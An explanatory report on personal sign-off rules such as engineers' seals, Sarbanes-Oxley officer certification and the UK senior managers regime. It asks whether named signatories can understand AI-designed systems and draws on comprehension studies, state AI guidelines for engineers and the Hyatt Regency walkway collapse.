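# Personal sign-off rules and human understanding of AI-designed systems

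## What does it mean to make a named person sign for a system?

A sign-off regime is a rule that allows a system, document or activity to go ahead only if a named person, the signatory, attests to it and answers personally for that statement. Engineers who seal building plans in the United States work under such a rule, and so do chief executives who certify their companies' accounts. The wording of the statement, called the attestation, determines what the signatory claims to know. Legislators wrote these rules for work that people did, but they matter for AI because it now does part of the design work, and the person who answers for the result may never have learned how it works.

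### Understanding as a by-product

People learn a good deal about a system by designing it. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) describes how programmers who write code from scratch, even messy code, come away with at least a partial mental model of it, whereas those who accept the same code from an AI may come away with much less. She saw the result in a course she taught, where one team of students had shipped features quickly for weeks, but by week eight its simplest changes were breaking other parts of the product. The students blamed untidy code, but when Storey went through it with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

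Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured how using a chatbot affects people's ability to find errors in small programs. Their 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, each wrote one short Java program unaided, produced another with a chatbot, and read only the task description for a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs and, without warning, asked the participants to find them. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with AI and 66.9% in code they had never seen.

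The gap between the first two figures is small, and the time saved explains why a firm might accept it. Writing the code took 24 minutes 41 seconds on average without the chatbot and 14 minutes 31 seconds with it, while searching for errors took only 30 seconds longer on the AI-assisted code. Oertel and colleagues warn that the extra time can exceed the time saved when someone has to correct or extend the code. Three participants who noticed little difference expected one to appear in bigger tasks, but the experiment did not test these. It also used a modest model that made mistakes. Five participants said that their own errors while programming had taught them where to look later, so users of a better model might learn less because they would have fewer mistakes to correct.

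In this report, an AI-designed system is one for which AI made most of the design decisions, so no human learned it by building it. The cost of understanding such a system is the time, money and delay it takes for a human to grasp how it works well enough to answer for it. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) describes a similar idea, comprehension debt, which it defines as the future time needed to understand code before anyone can safely change it.

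A hurried firm can put off understanding a system, because the system can run even when nobody understands it. The teams in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) did so knowingly. They accepted code that worked, and when it later broke, some of them had the AI diagnose and repair it too. Others may not notice that they have skipped this step. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a review of practitioners' writing, reports that a lack of understanding can stay hidden until a change or an incident requires it. Storey cites research in which people who adopted AI output with little scrutiny became more confident even where the AI was wrong. Most of this evidence comes from software. It is reasonable to infer that the same thing happens with bridges, lifts or bank ledgers, but so far this is only an inference.

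### Why name a person

If the only penalty for harm from a badly understood system is a fine on the firm, the firm can weigh the chance of paying it against the money it saves every year by not examining the system. Shareholders bear the cost of any fine, and the manager who cut the examination short may have already left with the bonus.

It is also hard to hold any one official morally responsible for a decision of the modern state, because so many officials contribute to it. The political theorist Thompson (2014) called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, an article first published in 1980. The usual answers are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame everyone together. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility, and argued for judging individuals by what they caused and what they willed.

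Lawmakers had the example of British banking in front of them. After the Libor interest-rate scandal, Parliament appointed some of its own members to a Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards. The Commission's report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), found that senior bankers' main excuse was ignorance, and that this ignorance "was not always accidental". Executives knew that nobody would punish them for what they could not see, and they "promptly donned the blindfolds". When they could not plausibly claim ignorance, they said that everyone had been party to the decision. The Commission called this the Murder on the Orient Express defence, after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects turn out to be guilty. In a parliamentary debate that December, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Banking* (2013), one speaker added the "Macavity defence" of "I didn't know" or "I wasn't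 there", named after T. S. Eliot's cat.

Using AI increases the number of people and organisations that contribute to a piece of work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists model developers, data providers, system integrators, institutions, funders and individual users among the contributors to a discovery made with AI, each with different knowledge and a different degree of control. The AI system cannot replace a human signatory, because it cannot lose a professional licence, go to prison or compensate anyone it harms.

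### Four features, and a lift

Suppose a city requires a licensed inspector to sign a certificate for each new passenger lift before it opens to the public. The value of the inspector's signature depends on four features of the rule, which are also useful for comparing the real regimes.

What a signature requires of the signer depends partly on the wording of the attestation. An elevator inspector who signs "I have tested the brake and the door locks" has to spend a morning in the shaft, while one who signs "The manufacturer has supplied a test report" only has to confirm that the report arrived.

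The fault standard is what an authority must show to punish the signatory. Suppose the brake slips and a passenger breaks an ankle. If the standard is knowledge, the city must prove that the inspector knew the brake was worn. If it is carelessness, the city need only show that a competent inspector would have found the wear. A rule can also require only proof that the brake failed, in which case she can be punished even if no inspection could have caught the defect.

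Who checks the signature, and how often, also matters. The city might re-examine one lift in twenty, chosen at random, or it might open the file only after an accident. If it waits for an accident, then until one happens, a certificate the inspector signed in the car park without examining the lift will look the same as one she signed after a morning in the shaft.

The remaining feature is what the signatory stands to lose. She may face a reprimand, a fine, the loss of her licence or, under some regimes, prison. A fine hurts only if her employer doesn't quietly reimburse it. Losing her licence means she can no longer practise. She weighs these penalties against what she gains by signing, which is mostly the fee and the next contract.

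These features interact, and a weak setting in one can undo a strong setting in another. If a rule combines the mild wording "I am aware of no defect" with a fault standard of knowledge, an inspector who never opens the machine room is safer from punishment than one who does, because she cannot know that the brake is worn. A heavier penalty makes this worse by giving her more reason to stay out. A fault standard of carelessness removes most of the appeal of this blindfold, which the Commission described. A heavy penalty that nobody is likely to impose has little effect either way.

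The inspector can do what the certificate describes if she has one lift a day, but with thirty she can only sign. Rubber-stamping is signing without the examination that the signature implies, so whether she has done it depends on the certificate's wording. If the certificate states only that a test report exists, and she has seen the report, she has signed honestly and not rubber-stamped anything, though her signature is almost no use.

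### What a signature can claim

Attestations differ in length and legal polish, but their signers all assert some combination of "I understand how this works", "I ran a sound process" and "I know of nothing wrong".

For the inspector, "I understand how this works" means she can explain why the brake engages when the cable goes slack, and what might stop it engaging. Of the three claims, it is the most useful to passengers and the hardest to make truthfully. Storey points out that software development has never required one person to understand an entire system, only that a team share enough understanding to change it safely. A rule that one signatory must understand the whole system may therefore require more than people managed before AI. But those people could consult each other. If human engineers wrote the lift's control program, the inspector can phone one of them with a question, whereas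 if an AI wrote it, there may be nobody to phone who knows the answer.

A signatory can also sincerely believe they understand a system and be wrong. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, 18 of the 33 participants who rated their own understanding gave the same score to the code they had written and the code they had produced with AI, though the group as a whole did worse on the AI code. The ratings had some value, since people who rated their understanding higher found errors faster. But ten participants admitted that they had checked the AI's code only superficially.

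"I ran a sound process" is a claim about the organisation rather than the lift. The city's head of inspections could sign it for ten thousand lifts without having ridden in one, as long as qualified people test them on schedule and report the faults they find to her. The claim therefore scales well, but it can be true while a particular brake is about to fail.

Someone who has not looked for problems can truthfully sign a statement that she knows of nothing wrong. The statement is useful only if she also has a duty to look, or if some process reports problems to her whether or not she wants to hear about them.

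### Three regimes

In the United States, state boards license professional engineers, who put a personal seal on their designs. NCEES's *Model Law* (2023), a template for state laws from the boards' national council, lets a board suspend or revoke the licence of an engineer who seals work prepared outside his or her "responsible charge", meaning direct control and personal supervision. *Responsible Charge*, from the engineers' professional society NSPE, goes further and says that reviewing finished drawings without having taken part in the design is not enough.

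Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and chief financial officer of an American company that files public reports must certify each annual and quarterly report. The U.S. Code (2010) requires them to certify that they have reviewed the report and that, "based on the officer's knowledge", it contains no untrue statement of a material fact. The same part of the code makes them responsible for internal controls that bring important information to them.

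The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime grew out of the Commission's proposals. It has applied to some financial firms since 2016 and to others since 2019, according to an adviser's *Client Briefing Note Phase 1 SMCR Changes* (2026). The regime makes a person responsible for part of the business rather than for a document. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in that area. The FCA adjusted the statement of responsibilities, among other elements of the regime, in its *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026).

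### Learning the system, or taking the blame

Those who favour personal liability expect it to change what the signatory does before signing. An inspector who could lose her licence withholds her signature until she gets the drawings, a day with the control program and somebody to explain it. Since the building cannot open without her signature, the owner has to provide the time and help she needs to understand the system, which he would otherwise have skipped. The Commission hoped for something like this when it wrote that senior executives should have "an incentive to know what is happening on their watch". Storey wants software teams to treat shared understanding as a deliverable, with time set aside for it, and a sign-off rule would at least create one person who cannot do her job without that understanding.

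Sceptics expect the signature to be a formality. The owner pays the inspector, the opening is on Friday, and the owner could hire someone else, so she signs. When the brake fails, the owner can blame her. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that a person who approves the result of an automated process in name only can appear accountable although nobody has really reviewed it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an even less comfortable position, in which the law requires professionals to use a certain system and then holds them responsible for the results.

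The sceptics can also cite the Commission's own findings. British regulators already approved individual bankers before 2013, under the Approved Persons Regime, and the Commission judged that this had created "a largely illusory impression of regulatory control over individuals". It blamed the regime's failure in practice to attribute meaningful responsibilities to anyone, so advocates of personal liability can fairly answer that the rule was badly drawn. But a rule that makes clear whom to punish still doesn't give that person the time or skill to understand what they sign for. The extra time needed might be a morning for a lift brake, but for a large AI-designed system it might be more than the firm will ever allow, and the signatory can then refuse every time or sign anyway.

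## Must an engineer understand a design before sealing it?

American engineering law answers this question indirectly, by requiring the engineer who seals a design to have directed the work. Someone who has directed a design from the start will normally understand it. But an engineer can direct a design without understanding it, or understand it without having directed it, when they inherit a half-finished project or when software produces the design in a few minutes. States already have rules for inherited projects, and since 2025 some regulators have been working out what to require of engineers who use AI.

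### What the seal certifies

Each state licenses its own engineers, and a licence from one gives no right to practise in another. The Model Law, reproduced in NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026), requires an applicant to be of good character, meet the board's education and experience requirements, pass its exams and supply five references. Many engineers hold several licences. The director of Ohio's board wrote in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2025) that roughly half of the 30,000 or so engineers and surveyors on the state's register live elsewhere. Boards also record penalties in a shared database, so an engineer who loses a licence in one state may soon have to explain the loss in others.

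The seal is an inked or electronic stamp that the engineer signs and dates. NSPE's guide for engineers, *What a PE Says with their Signature and Stamp* (2023), describes it as a legal statement that the engineer was in responsible charge of the work, and as a certification that the work is competent and meets the standard of care, which is the care and skill that engineers ordinarily use in similar circumstances. Falling short of that standard is ordinary carelessness, though a state may require something worse before it takes away a licence.

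The seal covers only the work it identifies, so if a structural engineer and an electrical engineer both seal a set of drawings, each has to mark which parts are theirs. Within that scope, NSPE puts the engineer's authority above the employer's on matters of public safety. If the design fails and the client sues, the firm's professional liability insurance may pay, but it cannot restore a licence the engineer has lost.

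The answer then depends on what "responsible charge" means. The Model Law defines it as direct control and personal supervision. This definition describes what the engineer did during the design process and does not mention understanding.

According to NSPE, the engineer must take an active part from conception to completion, and must either make the engineering decisions personally or have authority over the people who make them. The society's guide for engineers comes closer to a test of knowledge. Before sealing, engineers should have contributed to the documents while they could still be changed, be able to defend the sources of the data, and either have done the work themselves or "understand and support" what others did.

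Finished drawings show what the designers chose but seldom why, which supports NSPE's refusal to count a review of them as enough for sealing. A diligent reviewer could know a drawing better than a distracted supervisor does and still not know the reasons behind it. Consider a retaining wall beside a road. A reviewer can check that the wall is thick enough for the soil strength printed on the drawings. The engineer who ran the project also knows that a test boring at the north end struck water, that the designer first blamed a leaking pipe, and that the drains were added after an argument. If a contractor later proposes leaving out the drains to save money, that engineer will refuse, while the reviewer may not see why they matter.

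### Taking over someone else's design

Engineers retire, fall ill and change jobs in the middle of projects, so states need a way for one engineer to seal a design that another began. These cases and AI-made designs raise similar questions about how much an engineer must do to take responsibility for a design they did not work out themselves.

Under the Alabama Administrative Code's *Seal On Documents*, an engineer may take responsibility for documents someone else prepared only if that person is a licensed engineer or surveyor and the engineer has reviewed the documents in sufficient depth. A separate rule covers a successor engineer, who takes over responsible charge when the original engineer is unavailable, when the work adapts a standard design to a new site, or when the plan carries the seal of an engineer from another jurisdiction. The successor must perform all the professional services,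 build a complete design file with the design criteria, calculations and building code research, and prove this was done if asked. The successor may reuse only non-professional work, such as drafting, and only if it accurately reflects the successor's own work.

Alabama lets an engineer take over another engineer's drawings, but the successor must redo the reasoning behind them. If an engineer leaves a firm after finishing the drawings for a school roof, for example, the successor has to work out the snow load, look up what the code requires, and calculate whether the trusses can carry the load. If the results agree with the drawings, the drawings can stay. NSPE similarly advises a new engineer in charge to review every calculation, assemble a complete file and be able to endorse the design.

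Utah's statute is less strict. It lets an engineer seal a plan that another licensed engineer or architect prepared, after thoroughly reviewing it against the law and professional standards and making any necessary corrections. An engineer who takes responsibility for only part of a plan must identify that part and review it in the same way. The statute sets no minimum steps for the review, such as redoing the calculations, and does not require the engineer to have taken part in the design.

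Utah also lets an engineer review and seal plans from a person who is exempt from licensing, which neither Alabama's rule nor NSPE's position would allow. Of the two states' rules, this provision comes closest to covering AI designs, because it accepts a design that no licensed engineer worked on. An AI is not a person, so the statute does not cover its work directly, but an exempt builder who generated plans with an AI and gave them to an engineer could fairly argue that the provision applied.

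Alabama's rules fit AI badly. An engineer cannot seal an AI's design by reviewing it in depth, because no licensed engineer prepared it. The successor rule was written for designs whose original engineer has gone, so it would cover an AI's design only by analogy. If the Alabama board applied it that way, the engineer would have to repeat the calculations and the code research, and the AI would have saved only the drafting and perhaps the search for a good layout. Utah's approach would save far more work, but the engineer might know the design only in its finished form.

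### Plan stamping

An engineer who seals work they neither prepared nor supervised is plan stamping. For example, a builder or unlicensed designer who needs a seal to get a permit might pay an engineer to seal a finished set of drawings. The offence is falsely stating that the engineer was in charge of the drawings, so a board can suspend or revoke the licence even if the drawings are sound and nothing has failed.

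Boards have trouble detecting when an engineer has stamped a stranger's drawings, because the stamp looks the same as one on the engineer's own. An investigator has to look for calculations, correspondence and signs that the engineer made changes. This is one reason the Alabama Administrative Code treats work as done under responsible charge only if the engineer has documented that the conditions for it were met.

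Boards currently report more trouble with a related fraud, the use of engineers' seals without their knowledge. According to NCEES, complaints have risen about contractors on freelance websites such as Upwork and Fiverr who put real engineers' names and seals on their own work. The engineer often finds out when a dissatisfied client or confused official calls. Many of the contractors are abroad, and most boards have no authority over the websites, so NCEES's law enforcement committee recommended passing findings to state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission.

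One proposed remedy is to replace the stamp with digital authentication like that of banks. This would show who applied a seal and whether anyone had altered the file afterwards, which would stop much of the forgery. It would not stop plan stamping, because the plan stamper's signature is genuine.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The best-known American case on what a seal commits an engineer to concerns people who really were in charge of the design. On 17 July 1981, during a dance at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, two walkways hanging across the lobby, one at the fourth floor and the other directly below it at the second, fell onto the crowd and killed 114 people.

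The engineers' drawings had shown both walkways hanging from the same steel rods. Each rod ran from the ceiling through a beam under the fourth-floor walkway to a beam under the second-floor walkway, and a nut beneath each beam held that beam up. The rods were awkward to make because each needed a screw thread along much of its length so that a worker could wind the upper nut into place. The steel fabricator's version replaced each rod with two, one from the ceiling to the fourth-floor beam and the other from the fourth-floor beam to the second-floor beam.

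Suppose each walkway put ten tonnes on each hanger. With a single rod, the nut under the fourth-floor beam would have held only the ten tonnes from its own walkway, because the second-floor walkway would have hung directly from the rod. With two rods, the second-floor walkway hung from the fourth-floor beam, so the nut under that beam had to hold both loads, or twenty tonnes. The loads on the rods were the same in both designs, twenty tonnes on the upper length and ten on the lower, so a reviewer who checked only the rods would have found nothing wrong. The connection failed where the beam rested on the nut. Investigators from the National Bureau of Standards later found that even the original design would have fallen short of the city's building code.

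The change had appeared on the shop drawings, the detailed drawings from which a workshop cuts and drills the steel. The structural engineering firm reviewed, stamped and returned these drawings, though nobody had calculated whether the connection could carry its load. The engineers said that fabricators customarily designed such connections. The fabricator had assumed the connection was part of the engineers' design.

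Missouri revoked the licences of Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the structural drawings, and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer who ran the job under him. The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the revocations in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988). The court held that an engineer may let a fabricator design a connection but remains responsible for its safety, regardless of trade custom. Gillum was responsible for Duncan's failures because he had sealed the drawings.

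The court required gross negligence, which it understood as conscious indifference to a professional duty. This is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness, but a board can infer the indifference from what the engineer did and failed to do. An engineer who never looked at a connection is therefore not protected by ignorance of the flaw, so the deliberate ignorance of British bankers would not have worked as a defence in Missouri.

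The ruling would also apply to an engineer who takes a connection from an AI tool and assumes that the software has checked its strength. The case gives less reason to think that sign-off rules prevent failures. Gillum and Duncan had licences to lose and were involved in the design from early on, yet nobody checked the connection until it failed and killed people. A single collapse cannot settle whether people check more carefully when they must answer for the work by name, but psychologists have tested this in experiments.

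### What engineers must do when they use AI

Engineers have argued before about sealing work done by a computer. About 35 years ago, NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which publishes opinions on engineers' conduct, decided that an engineer could ethically seal documents made with computer-aided drafting and design software, provided the engineer had prepared them or directed those who did. In a later case, an engineer bought a CD-ROM and began offering to design whole facilities with no experience of such work. The board found this unethical and held that technology must never replace engineering judgment.

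The board applied the same reasoning to AI in NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025). Engineer A, an environmental engineer, had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and design changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. Engineer A was technically strong but less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to check drafts had just retired. So Engineer A gave the client's information to an AI program, which drafted the report, and used an AI drafting tool for the plans and specifications. The drafting tool was new to the market and unfamiliar to Engineer A.

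Engineer A checked the report closely, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases, but gave the plans only a cursory look and adjusted a few elements to suit the site. The client found the report satisfactory, though it seemed to have two authors. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

The ethics board judged Engineer A's work on the report partly ethical. Engineer A was competent in the subject and had verified the text, but had put the client's private information into an open tool without permission and had left out the technical citations. The board did not object to using the drafting tool for the plans, but found it unethical to seal and deliver them without having kept responsible charge of them. It also concluded that Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract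 required it, although it had said earlier in the same opinion that AI's large part in the work warranted disclosure.

The two findings are hard to reconcile with NSPE's definition of responsible charge. Software drafted both documents, and in both cases Engineer A's main contribution came afterwards. The board accepted the report because Engineer A checked it thoroughly, which the board compared to checking an intern's draft. For the plans, the board quoted the rule that reviewing afterwards is not enough, but it emphasized the cursory review and the errors that got through. It is unclear whether a thorough review of AI-made plans would have satisfied the board. Its account of good practice suggests that the engineer should set guidelines and constraints before the software starts, challenge what it produces, and accept the result only after understanding it.

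Unlike NSPE, state boards have power over licences. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) approved its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* on 16 July that year. The guidelines start from the state's existing rule that nobody may seal work without having been in responsible charge of it. That rule requires engineers to examine and direct work while it is in progress, and to be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions behind it.

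The board sets stricter rules for AI. Licensees must be able to understand, replicate and, if necessary, reproduce the results without relying on any AI program. They may enter only data they have verified. They should not use AI on a project for which they lack established competence, and they must keep records of the inputs, the processing methods, their assessments of the tool and the validation.

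Here the board explicitly requires engineers to understand the design. Responsible charge used to ensure this indirectly, because engineers learned the design by supervising the work, but an engineer who types a request and receives a finished floor plan has supervised very little.

How strict the replication rule is depends on what counts as reproducing a result. Suppose an AI tool lays out the two hundred steel beams of an office floor after comparing thousands of arrangements. A competent engineer could confirm by hand that any one of those beams will not bend too far, but would almost certainly have designed a different layout from scratch. If reproducing means confirming the numbers, the rule is strict but workable for this floor. If it means arriving at the same design, hardly anyone could comply, and much of the reason for using the tool would disappear. The first reading is more plausible,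 though even confirming the numbers may be impractical for very large designs.

The rule also depends on what the engineer is capable of reproducing, and someone who could recalculate all two hundred beams but has looked at only five still has that capability. The North Carolina Board partly covers this gap by requiring licensees to review and validate outputs regularly and to have full professional knowledge of every aspect of the work. It does not specify how many of the beams they should check.

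The rule that engineers may work only within their competence bars someone who has designed only car parks from using AI to design a hospital. But it relies on engineers having become competent, usually by designing things themselves. Engineers who draft with AI from the start of their careers may complete the required years of experience with less of the knowledge those years are supposed to represent.

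PEGNL, the engineering regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, approved its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* in May 2026. Engineers must take reasonable steps to verify that a tool works for the task, for example by testing it on problems with known answers and by seeing how its output changes when the inputs do. PEGNL accepts that nobody can fully verify a tool whose internal logic is hidden, as it is in most tools based on large language models. For these tools, it expects more human oversight and an independent review of the output before anyone relies on it.

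Engineers who use such tools must also show that the supplier is reputable, has published the tool's limitations, and offers something suitable for the work. An engineer could truthfully show all of this about a tool that had just produced a dangerous design, so protection depends on the separate duty to verify each output. The guideline accepts verification by "traditional methods or professional judgment". An engineer who recalculates a beam has used a traditional method, but one who looks at the drawing and thinks it seems about right might claim to have used professional judgment. In the guideline's stricter examples, AI may optimise a structural design if the engineer then checks the result manually against codes and standards, and sending out unverified AI drawings as final work is inappropriate.

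PEGNL also requires engineers to tell clients when AI has materially influenced the work, whereas NSPE's ethics board left disclosure to the contract. Engineers must record the tool, its version, its role and the checks they made. If someone complains, the regulator's complaints committee will consider this evidence, and an engineer cannot offer the software as a defence. Under both the Canadian guideline and the Missouri court's ruling, the engineer remains responsible for detail worked out by another person or by software.

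### The boards' debate, and whether they have punished anyone

The American boards have mostly discussed AI through their national council, NCEES. Delegates to its annual meeting in August 2025 adopted a position statement on the responsible use of AI in engineering and surveying, NCEES reported that October. The meeting also included workshops on AI, according to NCEES's *Minutes and Reference Material* (2025). Each state makes its own rules, so the statement does not change what any board can enforce.

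Since then the council's newsletter has carried a discussion about how investigators should treat AI. Michael Sims, an engineer on the law enforcement committee, argued in December 2025 that AI is allowable if there are guardrails and the licensee remains responsible. Chantell Cornett, who represents the public on Arizona's licensing board and is studying for a doctorate in structural engineering, continued the discussion in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026). She thinks investigators handling a complaint should ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly and under professional oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility for the output, instead of whether the engineer used AI.

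Cornett recommends that boards, firms and engineers first use AI for scheduling, summaries and correspondence, and gain experience there before using it on anything that needs a seal. She also expects guidance to stay inconsistent for some time, because lawmakers in all 50 states introduced AI bills in 2025 and 38 states together passed about a hundred measures.

Her test is sensible, but the investigator still has to decide what counts as appropriate oversight, which is the hardest part. Under North Carolina's replication rule, an investigator can at least ask the engineer to show where a number came from, working by hand and with an ordinary calculation program.

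The council does not appear to have planned any further action on AI for its August 2026 meeting. None of the 96 motions on the published agenda concerns AI, though delegates could add business at the meeting. The law enforcement committee reviewed the model rules on sealing, but its concern was forgery, and it recommended no change until the council settles on better security for seals. The Committee on Licensure proposed new definitions of seals and signatures that cover the signer's identity and whether anyone has altered the file.

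Probably no board has yet disciplined an engineer specifically over AI-produced work. Cornett, writing for investigators in June 2026, cited no such case, and the guidelines from North Carolina and from Newfoundland and Labrador don't mention one either. This is weak evidence, because a board would probably charge the engineer with a familiar violation, such as sealing work without responsible charge, and its published order might never mention AI. Complaints also tend to follow visible failures, and many buildings that AI helped to design have not been standing for long. In NSPE's case, the client caught the errors before construction, and a board has nothing to investigate when a client asks for a corrected drawing without filing a complaint.

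### Work that needs no seal

Much engineering in the United States never carries a seal because many states exempt engineers who design products or equipment for their own employer. The scope of this "industrial exemption" varies by state, and NSPE lists misunderstanding it among the common mistakes in deciding what needs a seal. A public bridge needs a licensed engineer's seal, while the design of a car or a washing machine generally does not. Manufacturers must meet safety regulations and can be sued, but no named engineer has to attest to having controlled the design.

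Engineering seals are rarely used for software, the field where the loss of human understanding is easiest to see. NCEES introduced a licensing exam for software engineers in 2013 but ended it in 2019, after few people had taken it.

The council's president, Elizabeth Beckett, raised a related difficulty in NCEES's newsletter in June 2026, asking how one would design licensing from scratch today. She named cybersecurity and digital models of physical places among the areas that do not always fit the traditional categories. She thought the profession should ask where the public is at risk and whether the present system deals with that risk, though she did not want to license everything. Any extension of licensing would face some political resistance. The director of Ohio's board wrote in the same newsletter the previous autumn that legislators and special interest groups had been pressing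 to weaken or abolish professional licensing.

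## What do company officers certify under Sarbanes-Oxley, and did it change anything?

In 2002 the US Congress required chief executives and chief financial officers to sign for their companies' accounts. An engineer who seals a design must have directed the work, but the chief executive of a large company cannot direct its bookkeeping in that sense, because the accounts sum up millions of transactions. The law therefore also required the officers to set up a system that would bring them the important facts, and to sign for that system.

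### Enron, WorldCom and the first certificates

*Assessing the Deterrent Effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Certification Provisions* (Lacey, George and Stoltenberg, 2005) describes how Enron, an energy trader in Houston, used complex partnerships to keep more than $500 million of debt off its books. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, and its shares, which had sold for more than $80 a year earlier, fell to pennies. The telecommunications company WorldCom recorded at least $3.8 billion of running costs as investments in 2001 and early 2002. A company subtracts running costs from the same year's profit but spreads the cost of an investment over many years, so WorldCom could report a profit of $1.5 billion for 2001.

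Jeffrey Skilling, a former Enron chief executive, told a congressional committee that he had not known of any accounting practices designed to hide debt. Engebretson and Meier (2011), in *The Perceived Effectiveness of the Officer Certification Requirement under Sarbanes-Oxley*, call this the "I-am-not-an-accountant-so-I-am-not-responsible" defence. British bankers gave the Parliamentary Commission much the same excuse a decade later.

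The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, acted before Congress did. Its order of 27 June 2002 required the senior officers of companies with revenues above $1.2 billion to swear that, to their knowledge, their financial reports were materially accurate and complete. In a study sent to the SEC, Griffin (2003), writing with David Lont, counted 947 companies on the SEC's list, of which 695 had to file by 14 August. Of these, 631 filed on time, but by the end of the next day only 334 of the certifications fully met the requirements. The oath led to very few corrections to past accounts, although newspapers had expected it to expose hidden frauds.

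President Bush had signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July, two weeks before the deadline. The act made certification permanent and extended it to every company that files periodic reports with the SEC, including small and foreign ones.

### What the officers sign

Section 302 of the act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to each sign the main certificate for every annual and quarterly report. The act gave the SEC 30 days to turn this requirement into a rule. The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) fixed the wording and barred officers from changing it, even in ways that seem trivial. An officer with doubts therefore cannot soften the certificate and must get the report corrected, disclose the problem in it, or refuse to sign. Because the wording is fixed, readers also cannot tell from a certificate how careful the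 officer was.

The certificate begins with a statement that the officer has reviewed the report. Neither Congress nor the SEC specified what a review involves. The SEC let each company develop a process that suited its business, and described the work of certifying as "reading and thinking critically" about each report. It estimated that this would take everyone involved a total of five extra hours for each annual report by a foreign company. For the standard American annual report, it expected its new rules to add about 35,000 hours a year to the 12.3 million that companies already spent, or about 0.3%. Regulators produce such estimates to satisfy paperwork law, and the estimates can be far too low, but these figures suggest that the SEC did not expect officers to investigate the accounts afresh.

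The officer next certifies that, "based on the officer's knowledge", the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omissions. A fact is material, roughly, if it would matter to a reasonable investor. An officer who doesn't know about a fraud can sign this truthfully even if the report is badly wrong. The SEC said the reference to knowledge was not meant to change officers' existing duties, and that certification created a new legal obligation but did not change the standard of liability.

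The officer also certifies, based on their knowledge, that the financial statements "fairly present" the company's condition and results. This covers more than compliance with accounting rules. The SEC interpreted it to include choosing suitable accounting policies and making any extra disclosures investors need for an accurate picture. Suppose a furniture chain sells its shops to a partnership it secretly controls, and its accountants find a rule that lets it leave the partnership's debts out of its accounts. The chief financial officer could not defend the certificate just by citing that rule.

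The remaining statements concern the company's internal controls, which are the procedures that catch mistakes and stop people from falsifying records. The officers accept responsibility for these controls and state that they designed them so that others in the company would report material information to the officers. Under the U.S. Code, they must also have evaluated the controls within the 90 days before the report and included their conclusions in it. They must have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any significant weakness in the controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with an important role in the controls. They must also report significant changes to the controls since the evaluation.

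The certificate contains two of the three claims a signatory might make. The officer says "I know of nothing wrong" about the contents of the report and "I ran a sound process" about the controls, but does not say "I understand how this works". A chief executive who could not explain how the company values its pension fund could honestly sign the whole certificate, provided that somebody competent did the valuation and would have reported any apparent problem.

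The statement about controls keeps officers from benefiting from ignorance. An officer who arranges never to hear bad news cannot truthfully say that he has designed controls to bring him material information. His lawyers would have to argue that the controls were adequate and happened to fail.

Section 404 requires outside experts to review a company's internal controls and disclose any weaknesses they find, according to *The Certification Effect of New Legislation* (Pozner, Mohliver and Moore, 2022). Because the review is expensive, legislators temporarily exempted companies whose publicly traded shares were worth less than $75 million, and the exemption became permanent in 2010. Officers of exempt companies still have to certify their companies' reports.

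### Prison, fines and lost bonuses

Section 906 requires a separate certificate that carries criminal penalties. In it, the chief executive and the chief financial officer state that the report "fully complies" with the reporting law and fairly presents the company's finances. This statement is not limited to what the officers know, so it is a stronger claim than the one in section 302. However, an officer commits the crime only by signing while "knowing" that the report falls short.

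Under the U.S. Code, an officer who knowingly makes a false certification faces up to a $1 million fine and 10 years in prison. If the officer also acts "willfully," the maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years. The section does not explain the difference, which is unclear because most people who sign something they know to be false do so on purpose. In American criminal law, "willfully" usually means that the person also knew the act was unlawful.

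An officer who signs a false certificate can lose money and a career without a criminal trial. The SEC can sue the officer, and shareholders can sue for fraud if they have evidence. Robert Zito, in *SOX 302 Certifications*, an article for lawyers first published in 2007, writes that a false certificate can also help the SEC show that someone is unfit to be an officer or director of a public company, which is grounds for a ban. Before the act, the SEC had to show "substantial unfitness" to obtain one.

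Under Section 304, if misconduct forces a company to restate (correct and reissue) its accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay the company any bonus and share-based pay they received in the 12 months after it first published the faulty accounts. They must also repay any profits from selling the company's shares in that period. The section does not specify whose misconduct counts.

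### Signatures all the way down

Because officers can be liable for facts they cannot check themselves, many companies use sub-certification, in which managers of divisions and subsidiaries sign certificates addressed to the officers and receive certificates from their own subordinates. According to Zito, neither the act nor the SEC's rule requires this practice, and attorneys, accountants and consultants devised it to support and protect the two certifying officers. By 2007 the forms were growing longer and more complex every year.

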